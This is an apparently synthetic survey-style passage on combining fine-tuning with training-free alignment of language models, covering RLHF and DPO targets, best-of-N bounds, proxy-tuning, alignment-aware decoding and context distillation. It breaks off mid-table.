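# Combining fine-tuning with training-free alignment of language models

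## Fine-tuning, training-free alignment and the case for combining them

Aligning a language model means getting its output to fit what people want from it, namely useful answers that are safe, legal and ethical. Pretraining alone does not achieve this. It teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that the resulting model may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions.

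Developers have two ways to close the gap. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further, changing its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. A training-free method leaves the parameters alone and acts at inference time, when the model produces a response, by changing the prompt, the choice of tokens or the finished text. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) divides the field in much the same way, into reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback and inference-time alignment. A hybrid scheme combines a parameter update with an inference-time method, so that both shape the behaviour users see.

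### How fine-tuning aligns a model

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts and the model trains to predict those responses token by token, as it did earlier with ordinary text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The method needs people who can write the ideal response, and it doesn't show the model which of two passable responses is better.

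Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects exactly that comparison. Labellers look at several outputs for one prompt and rank them, and a reward model trains on the rankings until it gives preferred responses higher scores. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores: a gap of zero means 50%, a gap of 2 means about 88%. The language model then generates responses, receives scores and updates its parameters to raise them, usually through an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). It does so under a penalty for straying from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before this step:

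maximise: average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model to responses that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

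InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, which was early evidence for training over prompting. Scores fell on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Mixing in further training on pretraining text reversed much of this drop.

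DPO (direct preference optimisation) drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each response they compare the probability under the model in training with the probability under the reference model. β times the logarithm of that ratio is the implicit reward, a score that the model carries in its own probabilities. The loss for a pair is

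−log σ(implicit reward of preferred response − implicit reward of rejected response)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap into a probability. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

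### Three places to act without training

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts training-free methods by when they act relative to decoding, the process by which a model picks the tokens of its response step by step.

Training-free methods that act before decoding can change only the input. URIAL, the method of Lin and colleagues, puts a system prompt and three fixed question-and-answer examples before every query to an untuned model. The example answers open by affirming the question, set out the details in order and close with a summary and any safety caveats. To motivate the method, Lin and colleagues took responses from a fine-tuned Llama 2 chat model and checked how the untuned version ranked each token. It ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%, and the disagreements were concentrated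 in stylistic and cautionary words such as "However" and "cannot". At every position, though, the untuned model saw the text that the tuned model had already written, including the opening words. The figures therefore suggest that an untuned model can continue a good answer, but they are weaker evidence that it would start one. URIAL's examples show the model how to start, and on a test of 1,000 instructions, untuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B with URIAL matched or outperformed their fine-tuned versions.

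A method can reweight the candidates for each token during decoding. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) trains a second language model on preference pairs so that its token probabilities serve as rewards, then uses it to guide a frozen model. At each step, the method multiplies the frozen model's probability for each token by the guide's probability raised to the power 1/β, and samples from the result. This takes one pass through each model per token. Earlier methods either scored half-written text with reward models trained only on complete responses, or wrote out a full response for every candidate token, which is slow. Xu and colleagues report results on a par with DPO, and a 7-billion-parameter guide was enough to steer a 70-billion-parameter model.

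After decoding, the only options are to filter or correct the answer. The survey's example of correction is Aligner, a separate model trained on the difference between original and corrected answers. It rewrites a finished answer to make it more helpful and less harmful. Aligner works without access to the first model's internals, but the user has to wait for both models to run.

### The survey's argument

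Pan and colleagues object to fine-tuning for three reasons. First, it can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. Second, it needs alignment data, labour and computing power. Adapters (small trainable add-ons to a frozen network) reduce the computing power needed, but not the data. Third, it needs access to the weights, which the makers of proprietary models rarely give.

Training-free methods escape most of this and meet other trouble. Every one of them adds work to each query, whether that means a longer prompt, a second model or a correction pass, and so adds delay. Methods that alter a model's internal activations can damage abilities unrelated to the trait in question. The limitation that matters most for hybrids is that a training-free method, on the survey's account, cannot draw on large alignment datasets and may therefore fail on cases unlike the handful it was built around,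 adversarial attacks above all. (Their own small comparison, on one Llama 2 chat model, is mixed on this.)

The access argument is also weaker than it first looks. According to the survey, methods that act during decoding do not work on closed models either, because they need the model's logits (the raw scores it gives each possible next token) or its internal states. The two families differ in the access they need only in that one must change the weights, while the other must read these values as the model runs.

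Pan and colleagues respond to these complementary weaknesses by calling for hybrids that combine fine-tuning's rich alignment data with the training-free family's freedom from parameter updates. The call is a single sentence among several suggestions for better generalisation. In an earlier survey, *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) listed training-free methods beside training algorithms in one framework, and hoped that a common view would help people combine the strengths of different strategies. Neither statement specifies a design. Taken literally, Pan and colleagues' proposal is impossible, because a large dataset can influence a model's behaviour only if some model's parameters are trained on it. Either the served model is trained and loses part of the training-free advantage, or another model is trained in its place.

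### One target, two approximations

The families can share the work because they pursue the same distribution. For each prompt x, the RLHF objective has an exact solution. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y. The best attainable model then gives each response the probability

target(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) adds up the product above the division sign over every possible response, so that the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) derives this with calculus: take the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability, add a multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, set the result to zero and solve. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) takes a shorter route and rewrites the objective itself. With the constant term kept in, the identity is

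average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference) = β × log Z(x) − β × KL(model ‖ target)

Z(x) does not depend on the model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when the model equals the target.

To see the effect of β, suppose the reference model gives a poor response (reward 0) a probability of 0.9 and a good response (reward 1) a probability of 0.1. The target gives the good response a probability of 0.11 when β is 10, 0.23 when β is 1, 0.45 when β is 0.5 and 0.86 when β is 0.25. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward responses among those the reference model can produce. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, so coverage, the probability a model gives to good responses in the first place,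 limits both families. According to *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), too large a β leaves the model close to where it started, while too small a β lets it overfit the reward and lose coherence and relevance.

In principle, the formula allows alignment without training, by using a reward to reweight the reference model's probabilities. *Drift* (2025) explains that Z(x) usually can't be computed, because it is a sum over all possible responses, and their number grows exponentially with length. Each family of methods avoids computing this sum in a different way.

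Fine-tuning trains the model's weights to approximate the target distribution. PPO samples responses, scores them and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. DPO instead rearranges the target's formula to express the reward as β × log(target / reference) plus a term in Z(x). The Z(x) term is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares them, leaving only the first term, the implicit reward.

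Decoding approximates the target distribution separately for each query. In log form, the formula adds r(x, y)/β to the reference model's log-probability. Xu and colleagues write the reward as a sum over tokens, which gives their multiplication rule. The rule normalizes probabilities at every token, whereas the formula normalizes them once over whole responses, so the rule samples from the target only approximately. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) also works token by token on a frozen model, using a value function to estimate the reward a partial response will receive once completed.

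The two approximations can also be combined. If training multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β₁) and decoding multiplies the result by exp(r/β₂), the combined effect is one stronger tilt with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. In the example above, training with β = 1 raises the probability of the good response to 0.23, and then decoding with β = 1 raises it to 0.45, the same as one step with β = 0.5. The two steps can also use different rewards. A developer could train for harmlessness and decode for brevity, and the tilts would still multiply. Training takes a lot of compute once and fixes β for all users, while decoding takes extra compute on every query but lets β vary between queries.

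### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling gets close to the target without intervening in token-level decoding. It draws N responses from the reference model, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) work out how much this improves the responses and how far it moves them from the reference model's output in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*.

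The gain from best-of-N is measured by its win rate, the chance that the selected response outscores a fresh response from the reference model, with ties counting half. This is at most N/(N+1). If we draw N+1 responses from the reference model and compare the best of the first N with the last one, each of the N+1 is equally likely to score highest, so the last one wins with probability 1/(N+1). Best-of-N moves the output distribution away from the reference model by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N−1)/N.

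For N = 4, the win rate is at most 4/5, or 0.80. The KL bound is log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms).

Many earlier papers treated the KL expression as an equality. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At N = 4, the true divergence is about 0.46 nats and the win rate is about 0.72, both below their bounds because duplicates and ties are common. The divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, for any N, while the formula grows without limit. For long responses, which the model will almost never repeat exactly, both bounds are close to exact as long as N is modest.

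In that regime, the formula also shows when drawing more samples stops being worthwhile. Sixteen samples give a win rate of about 0.94 at a divergence of 1.8 nats, and a thousand give 0.999 at 5.9. Each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples for every query. With a practical number of samples, best-of-N is hard to beat. In a worked example with three possible responses, its win rate for a given divergence was very close to the best achievable, though its response probabilities differed from those of the target. These win rates are based on the reward model's own scores, so if the reward model is flawed, best-of-N will select responses whose scores are mistakenly high.

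### What "training-free" leaves out

The term "training-free" applies only to the served model, the one that writes the response. The method may still rely on other models that were trained. Best-of-N needs a trained reward model, GenARM's guide learns from the same kind of preference pairs as DPO, and Aligner also has to be trained. The survey's claim that training-free methods cannot use large alignment datasets therefore holds only for some of them. It best fits URIAL, which uses three examples.

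It does not always describe the served model's past, either. Pan and colleagues concede among their limitations that a model may need prior fine-tuning before it responds well to training-free methods, and the model in their own comparison was a chat model that had already gone through alignment training. A fine-tuned assistant with a carefully written system prompt is a hybrid by any reasonable definition. So the open question is less whether to combine the families than which part of the work to give to each, and researchers have settled on four broad answers:

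1. Train a model, often a small one, and guide decoding with the difference between its trained and untrained versions.
2. Use prompts or repeated sampling to obtain good behaviour, then train the model to produce it unaided.
3. Apply prompts or steering vectors (directions added to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait) only while fine-tuning, and remove them before use.
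4. Fine-tune the model for the sampling procedure that will serve it, because, as Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) argue in *Compute Aligned Training*, ordinary fine-tuning optimises single samples and so fits badly with a procedure that filters or aggregates many.

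## Guiding decoding with the difference between a trained and an untrained model

Fine-tuning normally produces new weights for one model, so the developer has to train again when a larger or newer base model comes out. One way to combine fine-tuning with training-free methods lets the developer reuse the effect of training on later models. The developer trains a model, often a small one, measures how training changed its next-token probabilities, and applies the same change to the served model's probabilities as it generates text. The served model can be the trained model itself or a different model whose weights stay unchanged.

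Dividing the formula for the RLHF target by the reference model's probability shows why such a signal can exist:

tuned(y | x) ÷ untuned(y | x) = exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z(x)

The right-hand side contains only the reward and a constant for the prompt. A model from before training and the same model from after it therefore hold a reward function between them, and a developer can apply that function to a third model. For each candidate token, the rule is

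new probability = served × (tuned ÷ untuned)^s ÷ total

where the names stand for each model's probability for that token, s is the strength of the guidance, and the total adds up the numerators over the whole vocabulary so that the new probabilities sum to one. With logits, the multiplication becomes addition: served + s × (tuned − untuned).

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, a large served model and a small pair:

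| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Small model, untuned | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Small model, tuned | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Tuned ÷ untuned | 0.40 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Result at strength 1 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Result at strength 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

At strength 1, the large model's most likely option changes from A to B. At strength 0.5, B leads by a small margin, and at strength 0 the large model's probabilities are unchanged.

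The rule also works with models that never went through RLHF. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) explains that any fine-tuned model maximises its own implicit reward under a KL penalty for diverging from its pretrained parent, because multiplying the parent's probability by the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the parent's gives the tuned model's probability. This guarantees that the pair reproduces the tuned model only when the served model is the untuned parent. Evidence that the rule works with any other served model has to come from experiments.

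### A small pair guides a large model

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) introduced this substitution as emulated fine-tuning. Its main use is up-scaling, in which a small tuned model and its untuned parent steer a large pretrained model. Down-scaling does the reverse, but it requires a large tuned model, which a developer could usually serve directly. Varying the two sizes separately showed that a larger pretrained model mostly improved factual accuracy, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mostly improved helpfulness. Up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality over the small tuned model.

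Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, arrived at the same arithmetic independently and measured it on standard benchmarks. Their method, proxy-tuning, used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as the tuned half of the pair and its base version as the untuned half, and steered the base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. For the largest model they report these percentages:

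| Benchmark | 7B chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, open instructions (win rate) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, arithmetic word problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic outputs (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers both true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

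On average, proxy-tuning closed 91.1% of the performance gap between the untuned model and the chat model at 13B, and 88.1% at 70B. These averages somewhat overstate the method's success. On open instructions and arithmetic, the untuned models struggled to address the question at all, so part of the gap came from not answering, and the 7B chat model had already learned to answer. The proxy-tuned 70B model closed only about half the gap in arithmetic, but it outperformed the chat model on open TruthfulQA questions, which raised the average. Compared with the 7B chat model on its own, the proxy-tuned 70B model scored 9 points higher in arithmetic and 5.5 points higher on AlpacaFarm.

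Proxy-tuning did better than direct tuning on TruthfulQA. At 70B, 92.3% of the guided model's open-ended answers were true, against 85.8% for the chat model. Liu and colleagues suggest that guiding decoding may preserve knowledge that changing the weights damages. Greater caution could also explain the gain. The words whose probability rose most on this benchmark occur in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide". Truthfulness also kept rising as guidance increased to a strength of 2, while informativeness peaked at 0.4. But at strength 1 the guided answers were only one point less informative than the chat model's, so extra refusals can't account for the whole difference.

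The method did better in arithmetic when the small model was trained for that task. With this guidance, the 70B model reached 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the small model alone and 67.9% for the 70B model tuned directly. The guided model also put the final answer after four hash signs in over 99.7% of its solutions, although only the small model had been trained on that format. The guidance can therefore make a very unlikely token the most likely one.

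Liu and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model. The interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, which limited the test to multiple-choice questions about recent news. A pair of 7B models, one tuned and one untuned, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the tuned 7B model scored only 37.2% on its own. They had trained that model on articles retrieved for these same questions, so the small gain came under favourable conditions.

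Adding logits also requires a shared vocabulary, so token 5,000 has to mean the same thing in all three models. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the 256 basic units in which computers store text. Their algorithm lists every valid token sequence that covers the text so far, allowing the last token to run past the end. It then groups the sequences by the next byte they imply and adds up the probabilities in each group. The list stays short because token boundaries are uncertain only in the last few bytes. Once every model predicts bytes, the rule can be applied across model families.

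They guided Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned and an untuned OLMo 2 model of 1 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, compared with 51.9% for the small tuned model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, compared with 35.2% for the small tuned model. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to open instructions, the guided model scored 33.5%, the same as the small tuned model alone. So the large model's extra knowledge helped with arithmetic and factual questions but made no measurable difference to open-ended instruction following.

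### Training the guide for its later role

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning train the small model as if it would be used alone. In portable reward tuning, Chijiwa and colleagues instead train a reward network to correct the predictions of a frozen pretrained model. The network outputs one number, the reward, for each token in the vocabulary. In each training step, they add these rewards to the frozen model's log-probabilities, convert the sums to probabilities, and apply the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. They update only the reward network's weights. The loss raises the reward of the correct token and lowers the rewards of other tokens that the frozen model would tend to produce.

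To use the network with a new base model, the developer adds its outputs to the new model's log-probabilities. This requires one helper model instead of the two needed for emulated fine-tuning, but the vocabularies still have to match. In tests with Llama, Qwen and Falcon models, accuracy was comparable to that of emulated fine-tuning. Chijiwa and colleagues also tried a penalty that pulls the rewards for each input towards a constant. The penalty made the network less accurate when used alone, but it did not make the combined model worse and sometimes improved it. Apparently, a guide doesn't have to be a good model on its own, as long as its corrections are good.

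They also prove a limit on how much changing the base model can affect the guided model. If the KL divergence between the old and new base models is at most ε, and no token's exponentiated reward is too far above the average, then the divergence between the two guided models is at most on the order of √ε. This is reassuring for a small update to the same model, but ε may be large when moving from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion, or between model families, making the bound weak.

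Consistent proxy tuning starts from the same complaint about the mismatch between training and use. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, keep all three models of proxy-tuning but bring them together during training as well. The training loss applies to the combined logits

small model in training + α × (large model − small untuned model)

and updates only the small model. With α = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning of the small model, as in proxy-tuning. With α = 1, the small model trains under the conditions in which it will later work, and need not learn what the large model already does well. The method performed best when the value of α in training was close to the value in use. The price is some portability, because the small model's training now depends on one particular large model, and the developer needs that model's logits for all the training data.

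GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses its guide's log-probabilities directly as the reward, so it doesn't need to subtract those of an untuned version. *PARM* (2025) explains that the guide learns them from comparisons between responses the base model wrote. The tuned model in a proxy-tuning pair can come from any kind of fine-tuning, and can be a chat model that is free to download, whereas GenARM's guide needs its own training run on preference comparisons.

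Because rewards can be added together, GenARM can serve several objectives at once. According to *UniARM* (2026), GenARM trains one guide for each objective and combines their outputs using weights that express a user's preferences. A user can set the weights mostly for helpfulness and partly for brevity, for example, without further training. *PARM* instead uses a single guide and combines subsets of its parameters according to the same preference weights.

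### Whether a small model's change suits a large one

All of these schemes assume that a change learned at one model size is also right for another. The clearest test is by He et al., on six language tasks ranging from trivia to judging grammar. A directly tuned Llama 2 7B averaged 70.62%. Using that tuned model to guide the 13B model through ordinary proxy-tuning gave an average of 70.58%, so the larger model added nothing. Consistent proxy tuning raised the 13B model's average to 72.99%, while tuning it directly gave 76.49%.

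Proxy-tuning lowered accuracy on one task, the science questions in ARC-Challenge. The untuned 13B model answered 53.85% correctly, and the proxy-tuned model 50.17%. Direct tuning raised accuracy to 66.22%, so training on the data could improve the large model, but the change learned by the small model was wrong for it. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in programming. A 7B model specialised in code solved 68.9% of the problems in one benchmark within ten attempts, but the 13B model guided by it solved only 65.7%. They suspect that more general pretraining helps little once a model has specialised in a domain.

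This can happen in the three-token example, where the small pair changed the large model's first choice from A to B. If A was a correct fact that the large model had learned and the small one had not, the multiplication replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The ratio reflects a correction to the small model's errors, which differ from the large model's.

A further difficulty is present even if the small model learned the reward perfectly. The ratio between two models depends only on the reward for whole responses, but decoding uses the ratio for single tokens. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, derive what that ratio contains:

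log(tuned ÷ untuned) = (reward for this token + V after it − V before it) ÷ β

V, the value of the text so far, is an average of the reward still to come if the untuned model writes the rest, with extra weight given to good continuations. The ratio for a token therefore depends on how well the *small* model could continue from it. Suppose a token begins a long calculation that a small model would get wrong and a large one would get right. A perfectly tuned small model avoids that token, so its ratio steers the large model away from a calculation it would have done correctly.

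In the byte-level results, by contrast, a 1B pair from another family raised an 8B model's arithmetic score by more than 20 points. The 8B model probably gained a great deal from learning to work through problems step by step, a habit that models of different sizes can share. Transfer seems to work best for habits such as format, tone and reasoning before answering, and worst for specialised knowledge and skill. This explanation fits most of the figures, but none of these studies was designed to test it by separating habits from knowledge and skill. In practice, guidance is only worth using if it beats the small tuned model alone, which the developer already has and can run more cheaply.

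### A model guided by its own training

The assumption about size disappears if the tuned model, its parent and the served model are all versions of one model. The untuned version then takes two places in the formula:

new probability = untuned × (tuned ÷ untuned)^λ ÷ total

Setting λ = 0 gives the untuned model, and λ = 1 gives the tuned one. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two, and values above 1 go beyond the tuned model, extending the change that tuning made.

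*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* shows that applying λ is exactly equivalent to replacing β with β/λ in the RLHF target. The ratio equals exp(r/β) divided by a constant. Raising it to the power λ gives exp(λr/β) divided by another constant, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A developer who trained once with β = 1 can therefore set λ = 2 to approximate the model that training with β = 0.5 would have produced.

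Blending is useful in practice for finding a good β without a training run for each candidate value. The equivalence is exact only for whole responses, and only if training reached its optimum. Token-by-token decoding approximates it. A developer who has found a suitable λ can also train a single model to reproduce the blend. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) does this by using the blended distribution as a teacher, which removes the need to run two models for every token.

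### Alignment-aware decoding

Berdoz and colleagues go further and ask whether the RLHF target is what a developer should want to sample from. The target weighs each response by its reward *and* by its probability under the reference model. For two responses, the logarithm of their probability ratio under the target is

log(reference(y₁) ÷ reference(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) ÷ β

If the reference model is sufficiently more likely to produce the worse response, the first term outweighs the second, and even a perfectly trained model is more likely to produce that response. Suppose the reference model is nine times as likely to produce a poor response as a good one. The logarithm of nine is about 2.2, so if the good response's reward is higher by 1, the target gives it the higher probability only when β is below about 0.45. This happens even without errors in the reward, since the derivation uses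 the true reward. The optimum of DPO is the same target, so it has the same biases.

Alignment-aware decoding removes the reference term by choosing tokens on the ratio alone. It needs the DPO model and the SFT model, which is the same model after supervised fine-tuning and before DPO. For each token, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Run both models on the prompt and the text so far.
2. Find the DPO model's likeliest token. Discard every token whose DPO probability is less than α times that token's, with α = 0.1.
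3. Among the remaining tokens, pick the one with the highest ratio of DPO probability to SFT probability.
4. Add it to the text, and repeat until the chosen token marks the end of the response.

The plausibility filter in step 2 is essential. Suppose the SFT model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and the DPO model gives them 0.55, 0.38, 0.069 and 0.001. The ratios of DPO to SFT probability are 0.92, 1.27, 0.69 and 10. Without a filter, the algorithm would pick the last token, which is very unlikely under both models and whose ratio may well be noise. The filter discards every token with a DPO probability below 0.055, so the algorithm picks the second token. Ordinary greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would have picked the first. In terms of realignment, the method corresponds to letting λ grow without limit among the tokens that are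 plausible under the DPO model.

Berdoz and colleagues trained DPO models on 10% of each preference dataset. They graded the responses with an "oracle", a reward model trained on ten times as much data for most datasets. The baselines were greedy decoding, best-of-2 sampling and a form of emulated fine-tuning that uses the SFT model as both the base and the reference. The table gives average oracle rewards for Llama 3B on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, first for DPO with LoRA adapters and then for DPO on all the model's weights.

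| Method | UltraFeedback, adapters | UltraFeedback, all weights | HH-RLHF, adapters | HH-RLHF, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, SFT model | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.89 | −1.89 |
| Greedy, DPO model | 0.68 | 1.04 | −1.83 | 0.18 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.85 | 1.22 | −1.65 | 0.09 |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 1.04 | 0.50 | −1.74 | 0.47 |
| Alignment-aware decoding | 2.21 | 1.59 | −0.97 | 0.29 |

With adapters, alignment-aware decoding had the highest average reward on all six datasets and for all four models that Berdoz and colleagues tried. On UltraFeedback, the oracle scored its responses higher than those of each baseline between 67% and 86% of the time, depending on the model. On HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, it did so only 57% to 65% of the time. The oracle for HH-RLHF was the least accurate of those they trained and matched the labels on 70% of held-out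 pairs. Noise in the data may therefore have weakened both the training signal and the measurement.

Alignment-aware decoding has less to add when all the weights are trained. DPO with adapters had raised the score on UltraFeedback only from 0.58 to 0.68, which left much room for decoding to improve it. On HH-RLHF, full training with greedy decoding scored 0.18, far better than the −0.97 from guided decoding with adapters. Emulated fine-tuning also overtook alignment-aware decoding on the fully trained HH-RLHF model, where the oracle preferred alignment-aware decoding's responses only 35% of the time. Berdoz and colleagues explain that full training absorbs more of the preference signal into the weights and leaves less for decoding to exploit. Some of the method's advantage therefore comes from compensating for light training.

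On OLMo 2 models, whose developers had run DPO on all the weights with a large preference dataset, a GPT-4 judge preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy decoding 71.5% of the time at 7B and 75.2% at 13B. It preferred the method to emulated fine-tuning less often, 58.1% and 55.8% of the time. In a human study with 502 judgments on a Llama 3B model, raters preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy DPO 58.7% of the time, compared with 72% for the oracle. If those judgments were divided equally among the comparisons with the four baselines, each would have about 125, and 58.7% would be roughly two standard errors above 50%.

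Two further results show that the method depends heavily on its parent models. When Berdoz and colleagues replaced the SFT model with a smaller, general-purpose Llama chat model, as in an older technique called contrastive decoding, an 8B model's reward on the Argilla dataset fell from 5.90 to 2.79 or less, close to the 2.55 of plain greedy decoding. When they replaced the DPO model with one trained by PPO, the method helped on two datasets but failed badly on a third, Skywork, where it scored 3.02 against 10.4 for best-of-2. In theory, PPO has the same target as DPO, so the ratio of the PPO model's probabilities to the SFT model's should carry the same reward. Berdoz and colleagues attribute the failure to PPO not preserving the probability gap their method uses.

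### Feeding the decoded responses back into training

Good responses from a slow decoding method can be used to train a model to respond well with a faster one. Berdoz and colleagues started with a model trained by DPO on a tenth of the preference data. For the same prompts, they generated a preferred response with alignment-aware decoding and a rejected one with ordinary sampling, then ran DPO on these pairs. This required no new human labels, and the resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained on the full dataset.

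They repeated the experiment on UltraFeedback with 10% of the data and on Argilla with 5%. Under plain greedy decoding, the better of two variants beat the original DPO model 62.0% and 62.9% of the time, so some of the benefit remains without the second model. The paper is inconsistent about this variant's starting point, which matters for anyone reproducing the method. According to the main text, training continued from the DPO model, but according to the appendix, it restarted from the SFT model.

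A second round of training lowered the win rates. This round used the first round's model to generate new preferred responses, then trained again from the SFT model. The greedy win rate fell to 49.9% on UltraFeedback and 38.4% on Argilla. With alignment-aware decoding, the win rate on Argilla fell to 14.9%. The recommendation in the appendix is to stop after one round.

### Guiding only the opening, or correcting the text

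Guidance does not have to cover the whole response. *SafeDecoding*, a defence from 2024 against prompts that trick a chat model into harmful answers, applies it to the first few tokens only. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the chat model, the expert, to refuse harmful requests. At each of the opening steps, the method keeps the tokens that rank highly under both models and gives each one a score of

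original + α × (expert − original)

before rescaling the scores into probabilities. This adds a difference in probabilities, where proxy-tuning multiplies by a ratio, but the signal is again the change that training made. After the opening, the original model continues by itself. The design relies on the fact that a response which begins as a refusal tends to go on as one, much as URIAL's examples work by showing an untuned model how to start. It also means that nothing in the method acts on a response that turns harmful later.

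All these schemes need token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. *Aligner* (2024), which corrects finished answers, does not need them. A small model is enough for this because learning to correct an answer is easier than learning to write one, since much of a decent answer can stay as it is. Developers can train the corrector once and place it behind any other model, but it may fit some of them poorly, because it learned from the mistakes in its training answers and other models may make different ones.

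*Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects an answer sentence by sentence as it is generated. The served model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it depending on whether it is satisfactory, and the served model continues from the corrected text. An early correction can therefore change the rest of the answer, which is impossible when the corrector runs only on the finished answer.

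## Training a model to reproduce what prompts and repeated sampling achieve

A developer can avoid most of the extra computation an inference-time method needs for each query by using the method only to find good behaviour, then training the served model to behave the same way without it. Berdoz and colleagues did this on a small scale by running DPO on responses from alignment-aware decoding. The same idea works with prompts, repeated sampling and written safety rules, although what carries over into the weights differs between them.

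### Context distillation

A system prompt can make a model more careful or better at a task, but the model has to process it again with every query. Context distillation trains the prompt's effect into the weights. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A teacher model receives the prompt and the query. A student, often a copy of the same model, receives only the query and trains to match the teacher. The method needs no human labels, because the student learns from the difference the prompt makes to the teacher's probabilities.

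Ordinary context distillation trains the student on responses that the teacher wrote, so the student only learns to continue the teacher's text. In use, the student continues its own text. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from text that training never covered.

The method of Ye and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, closes this gap by training on the student's own responses, which is what "on-policy" means. Each training step goes as follows:

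1. The student receives a query without the prompt and writes a full response.
2. The teacher receives the prompt, the query and the student's response. It writes nothing, but computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that response.
3. At each position, the algorithm computes KL(student ‖ teacher) over the 256 tokens that the student considers likeliest, then averages over the response.
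4. The student's weights change so as to reduce this average.

If the student makes a mistake at the fortieth token, the teacher's probabilities at the forty-first show how to recover. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas a reward model gives one score for the whole response.

The direction of the KL divergence matters too. Ordinary context distillation minimises forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), and the on-policy version minimises reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher). Suppose the teacher gives two good answers a probability of 0.49 each and a bad answer 0.02, and suppose that the student is too small to match this exactly and can only end up in one of two states:

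| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
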